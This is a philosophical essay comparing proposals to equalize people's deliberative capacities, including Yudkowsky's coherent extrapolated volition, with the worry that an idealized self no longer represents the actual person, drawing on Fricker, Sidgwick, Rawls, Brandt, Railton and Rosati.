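# Equalizing Deliberative Capacities versus Preserving Who People Are

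## Unequal voice and the proposal to improve everyone's reasoning

Juries, town meetings, citizens' assemblies, committees and other groups settle many questions by talking. To take part, people need information, reasoning skill, speed, articulacy and some confidence, which together make up their deliberative capacities. People have these in very different amounts, and the views of those who have less often count for less. One family of proposals tries to correct this inequality by asking what each person would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then acting on those improved wishes. If the improvement brings everyone up to the same high level, the articulate lose their advantage. But better information and reasoning may also change what people want, and may change it most for those who started with the least. Those people would then get an equal say for values they do not now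 hold.

The problem comes up in moral philosophy, democratic theory and work on what goals a very powerful AI should have. Idealization means imagining a person with better information, reasoning or character and asking what that version would want. Extrapolation means reaching the improved version by predicting how the actual person would change, without stipulating in advance what an ideal person is like. The actual self is the person as they are now, and the idealized self is the version that either procedure produces.

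### How unequal voice arises

A person has an unequal voice when their views count for less in a discussion, either because their deliberative capacities are weaker or because listeners discount them. The two causes can look the same from outside, since in both cases the person has little effect on what the group decides. But they need different remedies, because teaching a speaker to reason better does not make listeners less prejudiced, and a fair hearing does not give a speaker arguments they lack.

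People who lack deliberative capacities often stay silent. Ballangé (2025), in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, studied the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–2022, for which the EU brought together 800 randomly selected citizens to discuss subjects such as migration and the rule of law. Some participants wanted to contribute but kept quiet because they thought they knew too little to say anything useful, which Ballangé calls epistemic self-exclusion. When a facilitator asked one participant why they were silent, they answered that they knew nothing about the subject. Others felt that they had no right to speak, whatever they knew, which Ballangé calls deferential self-exclusion. A young French participant, for example, felt out of place in the European Parliament. Ballangé formally interviewed only ten participants, so the study is better evidence that self-exclusion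 happens than of how often it does. It also shows that the two causes can be hard to separate, because confidence is one of a speaker's capacities, and a person may lack it because others have spent years treating them as someone who ought to defer.

Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analyzed 9,810 speeches from an online event in May 2021 at which 664 young Americans discussed electoral reform, climate policy and inequality in small groups. Men spoke 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. Participants with a bachelor's degree or higher spoke 30 percent longer than undergraduates on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. Participants with less education than the undergraduates were much more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke longer than the undergraduates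 did.

However, speaking more did not reliably bring more influence. Each group's average opinion moved toward the initial view of its advantaged members in 48 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the type of advantage, which is roughly what chance would produce. Most participants were students recruited through colleges, and software moderated the discussions, so influence may well be more unequal in other settings. Kim cites a 2006 study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, which reported that well-educated leaders of unstructured public meetings in sub-Saharan Africa strongly influenced less educated participants. Still, Kim's data do not support inferring unequal influence from unequal speaking time.

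The standard account of the listener's side is Fricker's (2007) *Testimonial Injustice*. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give the speaker less credibility than they otherwise would. Fricker's main case comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in Alabama in 1935, is tried for raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, prejudice distorts the jurors' judgment of what is true, so they sincerely believe he is guilty. When Robinson explains honestly that he helped Ewell because he felt sorry for her, he makes his position worse, because these jurors cannot tolerate a Black man's pity for a white woman. The verdict does not depend on how well he reasons, and greater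 eloquence would probably not have helped him.

Fricker does not count every shortfall in credibility as an injustice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a man she has been talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives his opinion on her specialty less weight than a colleague's. He is actually an ethicist in a medical department. He loses some credibility through her mistake, but Fricker sees no testimonial injustice because no prejudice was involved. Fricker holds that a hearer's duty is to match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth.

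That duty does not require believing everyone equally. If Carla knows little about dams, an engineer does not wrong her by doubting her estimate of the flood risk. But her lack of expertise is no reason to give less weight to what she wants for her valley. In an actual discussion, she would express the estimate and the wish together, so a listener who rightly doubts the estimate may wrongly dismiss the wish too.

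Kim cites an experiment that Beauvais published in 2021, in which identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared to be female. That difference came from the listeners, since the quality of the argument was the same. Outside experiments, the causes of unequal voice reinforce each other. Fricker gives most attention to prejudices that follow a person through many parts of life, including education and work, and a prejudice that reduces someone's credibility today may have limited their schooling ten years earlier.

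Her other kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make an important experience intelligible, to others or even to themselves, because their society lacks the concepts for it, and it lacks them because the group those people belong to has had too small a part in making shared concepts. The usual example is Carmita Wood, an American who left her job in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed unemployment insurance, she had no name for what had happened. She cited personal reasons, and the office turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came out of a meeting where she and other women were planning a public event about such treatment. Judged on the insurance form alone, Wood would have looked inarticulate. Yet more study of what her society already knew would not have helped her much, because the concept did not exist until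 people with the same experience talked together and produced it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for improving everyone, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), starts from a simple example. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

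Yudkowsky writes that a helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, give him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. These options differ in how far they leave Fred's own decision in place. That difference hardly matters with two boxes, because Fred would agree at once if someone explained, but it matters a great deal when the actual Fred could not follow the improved Fred's reasons.

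Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everybody. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should first act on the wishes humanity would agree on if we "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". He meant CEV as a starting procedure, which humanity's improved wishes could then revise or replace.

The diamond case illustrates "knew more." Fred learns a fact and chooses a different box, but his desire for the diamond doesn't change.

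"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach given time. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week of thought. He extends the phrase to cover thinking better, for instance with more neurons or computing power. He concedes that this may increase "distance", his term for how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person.

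The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" extends the changes to character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The AI would be altering Fred's motives in its model of him, though in a direction that Fred himself had set.

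People form their values among other people. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "had grown up farther together" to include their encounters with each other in the prediction, instead of predicting what each person would become alone in a padded cell. He does so partly because he thinks social forces help make people kinder.

Yudkowsky describes the ideal result as what would happen if someone upgraded your mind by adding new knowledge, had you sit and think for a year, and watched what you believed after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would approximate that outcome from a detailed model of you. The first two clauses act directly on deliberative capacities, "knew more" on information and "thought faster" on speed and reasoning skill. Articulacy and confidence would matter very little, because the AI would read a person's wish from the model and the person would not have to argue for it in front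 of anyone. The fourth clause complicates this a little. If the model includes people influencing one another, persuasion matters again, though among improved people, and somebody has to decide which kinds of influence to include. Yudkowsky expects the procedure to leave some of them out.

Upgrades of this kind need not make people more equal. If a quick thinker and a slow one get the same extra year to think, the quick one may finish further ahead. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes people as knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does and considering all the arguments. If everyone meets that standard, the gap between an eminent lawyer and someone who left school at twelve disappears. The proposal includes members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and it gives each person's improved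 wishes equal weight at the start.

Yudkowsky explained why he preferred improving everyone's reasoning to picking out the wise. When a correspondent suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual, he replied that he strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". And if even the best people alive are not good enough as they are, someone would have to extrapolate their volitions too, and there would be little reason to stop with them. CEV therefore offers an answer to unequal voice by improving everyone's reasoning in the model, so that nobody loses a vote for reasoning badly.

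### The same, similar, or entitled to speak

In Yudkowsky's second story about Fred, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the (invented) Islets of Langerhans, and someone wants his view on how to write an AI's code. He would need years of education before he could say anything relevant. Along the way he would reject many of the islanders' beliefs, and different possible Freds would end up writing different programs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

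Three questions are easy to confuse here, and they have different answers. The first is whether the educated Fred is the same individual as the actual one. Philosophers call this numerical identity, the sense in which a woman who retires is the same person as the girl who started school. Ordinary education does not replace one person with another, so for moderate improvements the answer seems to be yes. It is less clear for a mind that has absorbed everything an AI knows. The question is also odd, because nobody in CEV actually goes through the upgrades, so it has to be about what would be true if they did. The idealized self is a prediction, which Yudkowsky hopes the AI can make without simulating anyone in such detail that the simulation becomes a person.

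Recognizing Fred is a matter of qualitative identity, which means likeness in character and values. Likeness comes in degrees, and it does not follow from numerical identity, since the retired woman may share almost no opinions with the schoolgirl she once was. Likeness does not establish numerical identity either, because a stranger with Fred's tastes is not Fred.

Another question is whether the idealized self may speak for the actual one. A lawyer may speak for a client without being him or resembling him, because he has hired her. Even if the Fred of 2050 were certain to be the same individual as today's Fred, with much the same temperament, it would not follow that the later man's opinion overrules a refusal that Fred gives now. Yudkowsky firmly agrees where human beings are dealing with one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles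 it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks that a superintelligence calls for different precautions, but he does not base these on any authority in the idealized self. He writes that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

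Defenders and critics of idealization often answer one of these questions and then draw a conclusion about another. A defender may prove that the improved Fred is still Fred without showing that the actual Fred has to accept his judgment. And even if a critic proves that the improved Fred is nothing like the actual one, the improved Fred could still give good advice about where the diamond is.

### Ana, Ben, Carla and the dam

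An invented example illustrates the conflict. Ana, Ben and Carla have to take a common position on a dam. Positive numbers mean support and negative numbers mean opposition, on a scale with no fixed ends. In this example, each added unit of capacity raises a person's support by some amount *k*.

| | Capacity | Support now | Capacity added to reach 1.0 | Support afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
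| Ben | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.4*k* |
| Carla | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 + 0.8*k* |

If each person's view counts in proportion to capacity, the group's position is (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 1.8, or about +0.31, which favors the dam. With equal weights, the group's position is 0. Unequal voice therefore moves the result by about 0.31, mostly because Carla's view gets so little weight.

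Raising all three to a capacity of 1.0 makes their weights equal, as intended, but it also changes Ben's and Carla's views. The three new figures add up to 1.2*k*, so the group stands at 0.4*k*. Carla's view accounts for two thirds of the total change (0.8 of 1.2 units), and Ana's doesn't change. When *k* is above 0.78, the group is farther from the equal-weight result for their original views than it was under unequal voice. At *k* = 1, the group stands at +0.4 and Carla, previously the dam's only opponent, is indifferent to it.

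Whether that is bad depends on whether 0 was the right target. Someone who thinks informed wishes are the ones worth serving will see the +0.4 as a correction. Giving equal weight to everyone alive today can also be disputed. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that a rich person might propose weighting by current influence, and that others might want to count the dead or future generations, with no obvious way to settle who is right.

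It also matters why Carla's weight is 0.2. Suppose she reasons as well as Ana, and her weight is low only because the others believe her less than they should. Then she has suffered what Fricker describes. If the others give both her and Ben full weight, the group arrives at 0 without anyone changing their view. The choice between leveling people and leaving their values alone arises only for the part of unequal voice that comes from real differences in capacity.

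Ana's stillness is an artifact of putting the ceiling at her own level. Arbital puts it at the level of the AI. If that is 10 on the same scale, then Ana gains 9.0 units, Ben 9.4 and Carla 9.8, and Carla's share of the total change falls from two thirds to just over one third. The burden is now nearly even. But the group moves by 9.4*k*, so a *k* of about 0.03 is enough to carry it farther from 0 than unequal voice did, and Ana too has become someone whose opinion of the dam her present self might not recognize. Raising the ceiling makes the treatment more equal and the change larger for everyone. (CEV would not simply average the three opinions, as this example does. It looks for strong agreement among improved wishes, and where it finds none the AI is supposed to leave the matter open.)

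The direction and size of *k* are assumptions, and much of the dispute is about them. *k* could be close to zero if people's views of dams hardly depend on what they know. It could be negative if learning more turns Ben and Carla against the project. It could also differ between them. If Ben's is +1 and Carla's is −0.5, the group comes out at exactly 0 again, although Ben now supports the dam three times as strongly as before and Carla opposes it 1.5 times as strongly.

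Even if *k* were measured, the same value could reflect different kinds of change. Carla may oppose the dam because she mistakenly believes that it will flood her village. In that case her move is like Fred's switch from box A to box B, and she would thank whoever corrected her. Or she may oppose it because she cares about the river as it is, and the education that took her to 1.0 was one in which people learn to care about other things.

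## The case for letting a more capable version of a person speak for them

If Carla opposes the dam only because she mistakenly fears for her village, acting on her opposition would do nothing for her. Muehlhauser and Williamson give a starker example in an essay on the forum LessWrong comparing CEV with older ideas in moral philosophy. Someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, but it holds bleach. Hardly anyone would say that handing them the glass respects their values.

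Supporters of idealization see no reason, given cases like these, to correct only for mistakes about simple facts. People also reason carelessly, fail to imagine what a choice will be like, and decide in anger. Any of these can lead a person to choose against what they care about, just as a false belief can. If a version of Carla who knows where the water will go is a better guide to her interests than Carla is, perhaps a version who has also thought for longer is a better guide still. On what philosophers call a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want if you were fully informed and rational. Philosophers have disagreed about what else the idealized self needs, and every extra condition adds another way for that self to differ from the actual one.

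### From Sidgwick to Harsanyi

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), began with Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire. He objected that people often desire what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when they would do better to make peace. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so the effects have too little influence on what they want. Sidgwick therefore required a forecast of these effects that was "emotional as well as intellectual".

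Sidgwick also saw that a lack of regret proves little, because some conduct changes what a man wants. He may come to prefer a lesser good and live "the life of a contented pig" without ever feeling that he has lost anything. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good on the whole as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw, and could fully imagine, the consequences of every course open to him.

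If an education would leave Carla delighted with the dam, her later delight does not show that the dam was good for her all along. On Sidgwick's formula, that future is good for her only if she would want it today, foreseeing both the education and its effect on her. CEV looks less cautious, since Yudkowsky's ideal includes seeing what someone believes after fifty more years of growing up. But Yudkowsky adds that the procedure should count only the desires the person would want it to count, which gives the present self some control over the direction of that growth.

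Sidgwick was not quite satisfied with his formula because it involves only facts about what someone would desire, with no separate judgment of value. He thought a person's calm desire for their own good has authority over conflicting impulses, and he preferred to define that good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Much of the later work is an attempt to do without that extra authority.

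In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) tied a person's good to a plan of life. The plan must satisfy some undemanding principles of rational choice, and it must be the one the person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after carefully considering the consequences. Under one of these principles, a plan is better than another if it achieves everything the other does and more. A traveler who can do in Paris everything she hoped to do in Rome, and more, should go to Paris. Several plans usually satisfy the principles, and the person then makes an informed choice among them. Two people could therefore know the same facts, make no mistakes, and still have different goods.

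Rawls also relied on a less neutral assumption, which he called the Aristotelian Principle: other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more when those abilities are more complex. He considers the objection that someone who lacks the wider interests a more comprehensive plan would develop misses nothing by never acquiring them. He replies, in part, that human beings have a higher-order desire for the more comprehensive plan. If he is right, the deliberating version of a man with simple tastes will tend to choose a more complicated life than the man has now. That choice might reveal something about the man, or it might reflect a philosopher's taste for complexity, and we can't tell which from a general tendency among people.

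In 1979, Richard Brandt called the improvement "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the person draws on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every item that could affect a particular desire. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it (quoted in Murphy 1999). He summarized the test as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

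Nobody tells the patient what to care about. Suppose Carla opposes the dam partly because a film she saw as a child left her with a dread of reservoirs. She repeatedly goes over the safety record of similar dams, and the dread fades, so it was irrational in Brandt's sense. Her attachment to the river doesn't fade. It counts as rational, however odd it seems to Ana, because the test doesn't depend on what Carla is attached to.

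Brandt's patient is not omniscient either. Rosati (1995) points out that Brandt required only available information, so his theory is not quite a full-information account. This keeps the patient fairly close to an actual, well-read person, but Rosati thinks the restriction invites obvious objections. One is that the wish to drink from a poisoned well passes Brandt's test if nobody has yet discovered the poison.

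The economist John Harsanyi extended the idea from personal good to public policy. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behavior from their "true" preferences. In a 1982 passage that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, he defined true preferences as those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and the state of mind most favorable to rational choice. The last condition rules out decisions made in panic or fury. He wanted society to add up people's true preferences, and he insisted that a person's own preferences, once corrected in this way, remain the final test of what is good for them.

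But he would leave sadism, envy and malice out of the sum even when they survive correction. He justified this by the goodwill on which he thought morality rests, not by anything about the sadist. Yudkowsky set aside Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred himself hoped to outgrow it. If Fred had no such hope, his hatred would still count. Yudkowsky admits that CEV could therefore turn out badly if most people, once extrapolated, did not care about being kind.

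### Why everyone, and not only the wise

An account of what is good for one person doesn't settle how much each person's improved wishes should count against everyone else's. The argument for counting them equally starts with people who say nothing. The participant in Ballangé's study who claimed to know nothing about the subject would still have to live with EU policy on it. Such silence is good evidence that someone lacks knowledge or confidence, but not that they lack values.

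Yudkowsky makes a similar point with Fred, the islander who cannot write an AI's code. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips. His wishes apply to the question, and he lacks only the knowledge to see how. Extrapolation could in principle identify those wishes without requiring him to be eloquent, while a vote or a discussion would miss them unless someone educated him first. So a supporter of idealization can claim to take inarticulate people more seriously than a critic who counts only what they manage to express.

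Yudkowsky's correspondent preferred to look to rare individuals, and suggested that their vision might be what most people would eventually want once they were wise and smart enough. Yudkowsky answered that extrapolated volition is supposed to guess exactly this. If the rest of humanity would come to share the vision, extrapolating everyone's volition will find it without giving anyone extra votes. If they would never share it, even after every improvement, it is hard to see in what sense the vision was humanity's.

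Yudkowsky also asked where the standard of wisdom would come from. You can't work out what "flongy", a word he invented, means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier. You can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that improved self refine the definition, but the process has to start from somebody's present judgment. Letting people nominate themselves would favor the conceited. If the programmers choose the criteria, they are, in his phrase, "taking over the world by proxy". If everyone's improved self helps set the standard, the AI has already extrapolated everyone, which is what Yudkowsky recommended.

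This is a strong argument against handing power to a select few, but part of it also applies to CEV, because programmers who leave "wisdom" undefined still have to define "knew more" and "thought faster". Yudkowsky accepts this, since even a procedure that people can later revise needs a starting point. "Knew more" is at least easier to agree on than "wiser", because people who disagree about who is wise can still agree about which box holds the diamond. They may find it harder to agree on what counts as better thinking.

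Equal votes protect Fred only if the improved Fred still represents him. If every improved islander came to hold the opinions of the wisest people alive, equal votes would produce the same decisions as rule by the wise.

Yudkowsky's other reason for extrapolating people's wishes applies equally to those who can express them well and those who can't. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery everywhere, and he thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI that permanently served the wishes people had in 1800 would have preserved those attitudes, and he doubts that present attitudes are free of comparable mistakes. The example is powerful, but it supports more than one remedy. Americans who supported slavery did need better values, but they could also have begun by giving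 a fair hearing to enslaved people, who already objected to slavery and didn't need better values to do so.

Yudkowsky limits what the improved selves would decide, which makes the proposal easier to accept. He hopes they would provide something like emergency first aid to civilization, and perhaps a small set of background rules, leaving people to run their own lives. He also expects direct voting to take over once people have enough knowledge and experience for their decisions to match their volitions. The idealized self would then resemble a guardian whose powers end when the child comes of age.

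### Asking for advice

On the crudest theory of this family, something is good for you if and only if you desire it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers strengthened it, one objection at a time:

1. You may want a drug without knowing what it will do to you in ten years. So we ask what you would want if you had full information about the drug and its effects.
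2. You may know all about the drug and nothing about the alternatives, or you may be unable to follow what you are told. So we add information about every life open to you and the intelligence to understand it.
3. You cannot tell which of two films you would prefer without knowing how each would affect you. So we add the experience of all those lives.
4. You may know all this and still choose badly. So we add instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing means to your ends.

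Each addition addresses a difficulty, but by the end the idealized self has lived every life available to the actual self and has the intellect to understand them all. (Rosati and the philosopher David Sobel doubt that anyone could keep so many lives in mind at once.) Such a person knows far more than you do about what you might want, but has needs and tastes of their own.

Muehlhauser and Williamson use a trip to the cinema to illustrate the difference in needs. If you want to see a film, it is worth looking up when it starts. Your fully informed self already knows all the start times, so it has no desire to look them up. If what is good for you is simply what that self would desire, then looking up the times is not good for you, which is absurd. Your fully informed self lacks this desire because it is in a different position from you, not because it has made a mistake.

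Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self would love to spend the evening on a hard problem, but the laborer would not, and the idealized self's enthusiasm is very weak evidence of what would make the laborer's life go well. This is more troubling than the cinema case because the changes that qualified the idealized self to judge also changed his tastes.

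Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids both problems by having a person's idealized self advise the actual self rather than choose for itself. Philosophers call this the advice model. Railton takes an actual individual, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of his body, mind, circumstances and history, and faultless instrumental rationality. He then asks what this idealized self, A+, would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

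A+ doesn't need a list of start times, but he would want to look them up if he were about to become as ignorant as A. An A+ who loves theorems can see that a man with the laborer's schooling would get nothing from an evening of proofs. But Railton also lets A+ consider A's ability to acquire new tastes. If the laborer would take to mathematics after a good evening class, A+ might recommend the class.

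Railton's own example is Lonnie, who is traveling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Later in the example, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then happens to buy some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. By morning he is much better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, without learning why they help.

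Lonnie reaches the adviser's conclusion by trial and error. This is one of the best points in favor of the advice model, because it suggests that an idealized self can recommend things people would have come to want on their own. But Railton warns that trial and error is unreliable. People may never recognize some of their most basic interests, and their culture can teach them wants that conflict with those interests. An informed adviser would help these people most, but they are also the least able to check the advice against their own experience.

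The advice model would also change the result in the dam example. Take *k* = 1, so that raising Carla to full capacity moves her from −0.8 to 0. Suppose that 0.3 of this change comes from learning that the village is safe, and 0.5 from a new enthusiasm for hydraulic engineering. The improved Carla is neutral herself, but she can see that the actual Carla doesn't share her enthusiasm. Her advice will therefore be −0.5, the position of someone who still loves the river but no longer fears a flood. If Ben's change divides in the same proportion, his figure is +0.35 instead of +0.6, and the group's position is +0.15 instead of +0.4. That is closer to the equal-weight result of 0 than the +0.31 that came from unequal voice. Asking for advice thus removes most of the shift away from the equal-weight result that leveling people up caused, provided that the adviser can tell which part of her own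 change to pass on.

### The standard the adviser needs

Shemmer objects that the advice model does not specify how the adviser should do this. Suppose John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. We can infer something about John's goals from this, but not that cleaning the path is good for the neighbor. An idealized self who wants something for the actual self is in a similar position. If he wants leisure for himself and hard labor for his actual self, we would conclude that he perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard labor is good for his actual self.

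So the adviser has to adjust his own preferences to suit someone else, and he needs a standard for doing so. Shemmer considers the appealing standard that the adviser should want for the actual self everything he wants for himself, except what the actual self would not enjoy. An adviser with a refined palate would then recommend cheaper wine, because the actual self would get too little pleasure from the expensive bottle to justify the price. But this standard relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being, which the theory was meant to explain. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent has the same defect, because being benevolent toward someone means aiming at their well-being. Your well-being would then be defined as whatever someone who aims at your well-being would recommend.

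Railton's wording gives him part of an answer. A+ has to say what he would want to want if he were to step into A's shoes, so ordinary concern for his own future may take the place of benevolence. The man who prescribed hard labor would be prescribing it for himself. This addresses malice better than differences in taste. If the lover of theorems imagines himself in the laborer's position, he must still choose between imagining the evening with his own love of theorems and imagining it with the laborer's indifference to them. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside completely.

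In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith held that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, the missing standard matters less, because anyone who became fully rational would arrive at it without our having to know it in advance. Carla and Ana might still receive different advice, since a person's tastes can be part of their circumstances, but every fully rational adviser would tell Carla the same thing. Ana's idealized self could therefore advise Carla as well as Carla's own could. This agreement makes the advice more impressive but harder to describe as Carla speaking.

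Smith supports the claim by observing that moral argument tends to bring people to agree. That gives some reason to expect more rational people to agree more, but not completely. Railton makes the weaker suggestion that as people become more alike in their beliefs, they tend to become more alike in their desires. He still expects different kinds of life to suit different people.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes less than Smith's. He expects some disagreements to disappear because they depend on factual guesses or poor reasoning. He also thinks that kind wishes reinforce each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, whereas two peoples who hate each other want incompatible things. If people's improved wishes still conflict, he accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense.

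Shemmer's own solution lets the adviser recommend only what someone could in principle justify to the actual self, or to a person the actual self has reason to trust. He finds that this rules out too much. Shemmer imagines wanting to see the latest Bond film. His informed self has seen it and had a terrible time, and a good drama would have suited him much better. But the Bond film is a good action film, and he was in the mood for one. Nothing the adviser could tell him beforehand would correct a mistake or serve an aim he already had, so the adviser can't justify steering him to the drama. Most people would still say that the drama would have been better for him. Limiting advisers to the actual self's present aims can keep them from imposing their own tastes, but it also keeps them from recommending anything that person has yet to discover they like.

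### Defining what people value and finding it out

The circularity charge applies to definitions, and Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that CEV does not have to be one. Advice theories are usually meant to define what it is for something to be good for a person. They therefore have to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, and a single absurd answer is a serious problem. Extrapolating an individual's wishes, which Muehlhauser and Williamson call Personal CEV, is meant to help an AI learn what that person values, accurately enough to make a good choice about what to build next. It can be wrong now and then and still be worth using.

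This does remove the circularity. A caring doctor can help us find out what would make a patient healthy, even though we can't define health as whatever a caring doctor recommends if "caring" means wanting the patient to be healthy. A benevolent idealized self could be useful in the same way.

Someone still has to build the adviser, however. In a comment beneath Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy undergraduate who tells a chess programmer to make the program play "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones. The advice is correct but doesn't help, because the programmer needs something a computer can work with, such as a test for whether a position is won. "Consult a benevolent version of Carla" has the same problem. The circularity objection therefore remains as an engineering problem. The AI has no instruction to follow until someone can specify what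 serving Carla would involve, or how an AI could learn this from her.

In the most promising specification in Yudkowsky's comment, which does not mention benevolence, the AI would model how a person makes decisions and separate what they ultimately value from what they believe. It would then replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the decision again. The person who reached for the bleach now reaches for water. Nobody has had to adjust their tastes, which the procedure was never meant to change. Yudkowsky adds that human decision-making is too messy for one such substitution to be enough. The dam example shows why, because Carla's beliefs about the river developed together with her love for it, and it may not be possible to replace those beliefs without changing that love.

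Treating the idealized self as evidence also answers one version of the worry about identity, which is that the improved Carla is somebody else. If she is only a source of information about the actual Carla, she doesn't need to be the same person.

But people can check a thermometer's readings, whereas they can check only some of what an improved self tells them. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because of those facts. Lonnie can confirm the advice by drinking some and feeling better. Carla can confirm that her village is safe by looking at a map of the reservoir. If the improved Carla reports that the river matters less than she used to think, there is no comparable test. She would say this whether she had found out what Carla valued all along or her education had given her new values. Railton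 recognized that improving someone's mind may disturb the very desires we wanted to measure, and he called for a "perturbation theory" to correct for the disturbance, but he did not supply one. The actual Carla's protest is the most direct independent evidence available, and the supporter of idealization proposes to overrule it.

The reply therefore weakens the identity worry but doesn't remove it. The improved Carla is no longer the wrong person to define Carla's good, but she may report it unreliably, and the more the improvement changes her, the less reason there is to trust her report. There may also be no fact for her to report. Perhaps nothing about Carla now settles what she would think of the river after ten years of studying hydrology, and different courses of study might lead her to different opinions.

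Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest consulting several versions of a person. In a model they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI would simulate many versions, starting from different times in the person's life and developing along different paths, and some of these would form a parliament that votes and trades. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, since a wish that turns up on every path is unlikely to be the product of one particular education, though it could still be the product of education in general. Somebody also has to choose the members. As they point out, if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, a parliament chosen at random might consist mostly of insane members.

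Even very good evidence of what someone would want doesn't give others permission to act on it. It comes closest to permission when nobody can ask the person. If a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, acting on the best estimate of what he would want is usually the most respectful thing a doctor can do. Fred, who has never heard of AI, is a little like that patient, but Carla has been asked about the dam and has said no.

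## The objection that a fully improved self is a stranger

Suppose someone tells Carla that she would accept the dam if she understood everything about it. She might answer that a fully informed woman may well accept it, but that she is not that woman and doesn't see why that woman's opinion should count. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) developed this kind of answer into a general argument against full-information accounts.

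Rosati has in mind larger choices than one about a dam. People sometimes have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life that develops their intellect and one that develops their empathy. Each life would give them different loves, aversions and pleasures, and she asks how anyone is to compare these lives.

### Why the actual person should care

Rosati starts from internalism, the requirement that what is good for you must connect with something you care about. On her version, as Shemmer reports it, learning that you would want something under ideal conditions should have some pull on you, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. Simple factual corrections pass this test. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defense attorney, not the accused. Anyone who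 had made that mistake would be glad to be corrected.

Other facts are harder to take in. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser would have to empathize with them, which the woman may be unable to do. The adviser would then want her to stop criticizing them. But because this advice comes from an empathy she doesn't have, she may care no more about it than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of them would order.

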